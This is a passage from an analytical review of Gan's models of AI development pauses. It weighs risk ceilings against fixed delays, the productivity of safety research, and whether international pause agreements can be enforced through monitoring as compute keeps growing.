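Under the 5% ceiling and 30-month limit of Gan's scenario, a lab can't learn enough in time if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Even 57% may not be enough, since the calculation allows no compute for developing better models.

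Gan's solution is to do only safety research for the first year, then follow the original development schedule with an eighth of the lab's compute and put the rest into safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. If it is between 57% and 69% as productive, Gan has neither found a policy that keeps both nor shown that none exists.

At the 69% level, the chance of catastrophe over the takeoff is 8%. Customers would receive no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning followed by a smaller safety effort would be enough. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 8%.

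If the government must choose between a ceiling on danger and a fixed delay, its choice determines whether the delay or the danger increases when safety research is less productive than assumed. Under the ceiling, the delay grows to 25 months if the research is half as productive as assumed and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rule that fixes compute shares keeps the delay at a year but lets the danger vary. In one example, the lab may use only 7.7% of its compute for capability research and must use 25% for safety. If that safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

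Better evidence about safety research would therefore make both promises easier to keep. Gan also assumes that labs obey the rules and that outside assessors can measure the hazard, which nobody has yet shown how to do reliably. A monthly ceiling can also allow a high total risk. A hazard of 5% a month for the full 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, although the policies in the scenario stay far below that because their hazard is low for most of the takeoff.

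### What happens if a rival keeps going

A common objection to pausing is that a government that restrains only its own companies may lose the lead to another country. An international effort like the one AI company employees requested in their open letter could address this objection.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower makes progress through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying becomes less useful as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan then calculates that copying must account for 81% of the follower's initial progress. If better security halved the rate of copying, the leader could stay ahead almost three months longer.

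A safety rule in one country can increase the risk to the world if the other country races. Taken alone, Gan's monthly risk ceiling lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader from 75% to 65%. But if the follower races, it raises the overall chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most at the highest levels of capability, where a follower with weaker safety research can then catch up.

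If both countries pause for a year and continue their safety research, the risk falls from 80% to 27%. A two-year pause lowers it to 7%, but only if the first country to complete its takeoff ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to defend everyone. If the other country still goes through its own dangerous takeoff, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%.

### Why agreements wear out

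Each country also needs time to respond if the other secretly resumes development. The time available shrinks during a pause even if both sides comply, because chips accumulate and a secret project can use more of them. With compute doubling every six months, the follower could catch the leader in 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, in 8.6 months if it resumed after a year, and in 5.7 months if it resumed after two years.

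Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring to prevent cheating. Each values a joint pause at 2.5, an open race at 1 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. A country that gets caught in time ends up in an open race, because its rival resumes development. If *q* is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

$$3.2(1-q)+1\times q\le 2.5$$

so *q* must be at least 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep *q* at that level, which costs more. After 18.9 months, monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

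| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Countries need two months to resume after detecting cheating | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to equally good safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

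Shared safety commitments make a joint pause more valuable and cheating less tempting. Agreement is harder for countries with equal compute, because a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would be enough for them to start an agreement.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan had no evidence of how much countries value each outcome. The example also assumes milder risks than the takeoff model. With the takeoff model's risks, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so deadly that neither side would believe the other's threat to resume. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the countries have less to gain from pausing and the agreement fails almost immediately.

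The minimum level of monitoring is also not very reassuring, because it leaves cheaters worse off on average but still gives a country that cheats a 68% chance of escaping detection until it is too late. Even an undetected cheater might not win. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes on schedule after three years and still completes its takeoff first. The calculation therefore applies best if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance if a country could use it to attack.

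The AI Futures Project's Plan A would require an agreement to last much longer than 18.9 months. Under the plan, the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited facilities.

In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so a limit on new chips would stop it from shrinking. The limit would also reduce the compute overhang, which the AI Futures Project fears could cause a very fast takeoff when an agreement ends. Inspectors would still have to look for secret progress in algorithms, which is harder to detect than a new data centre.
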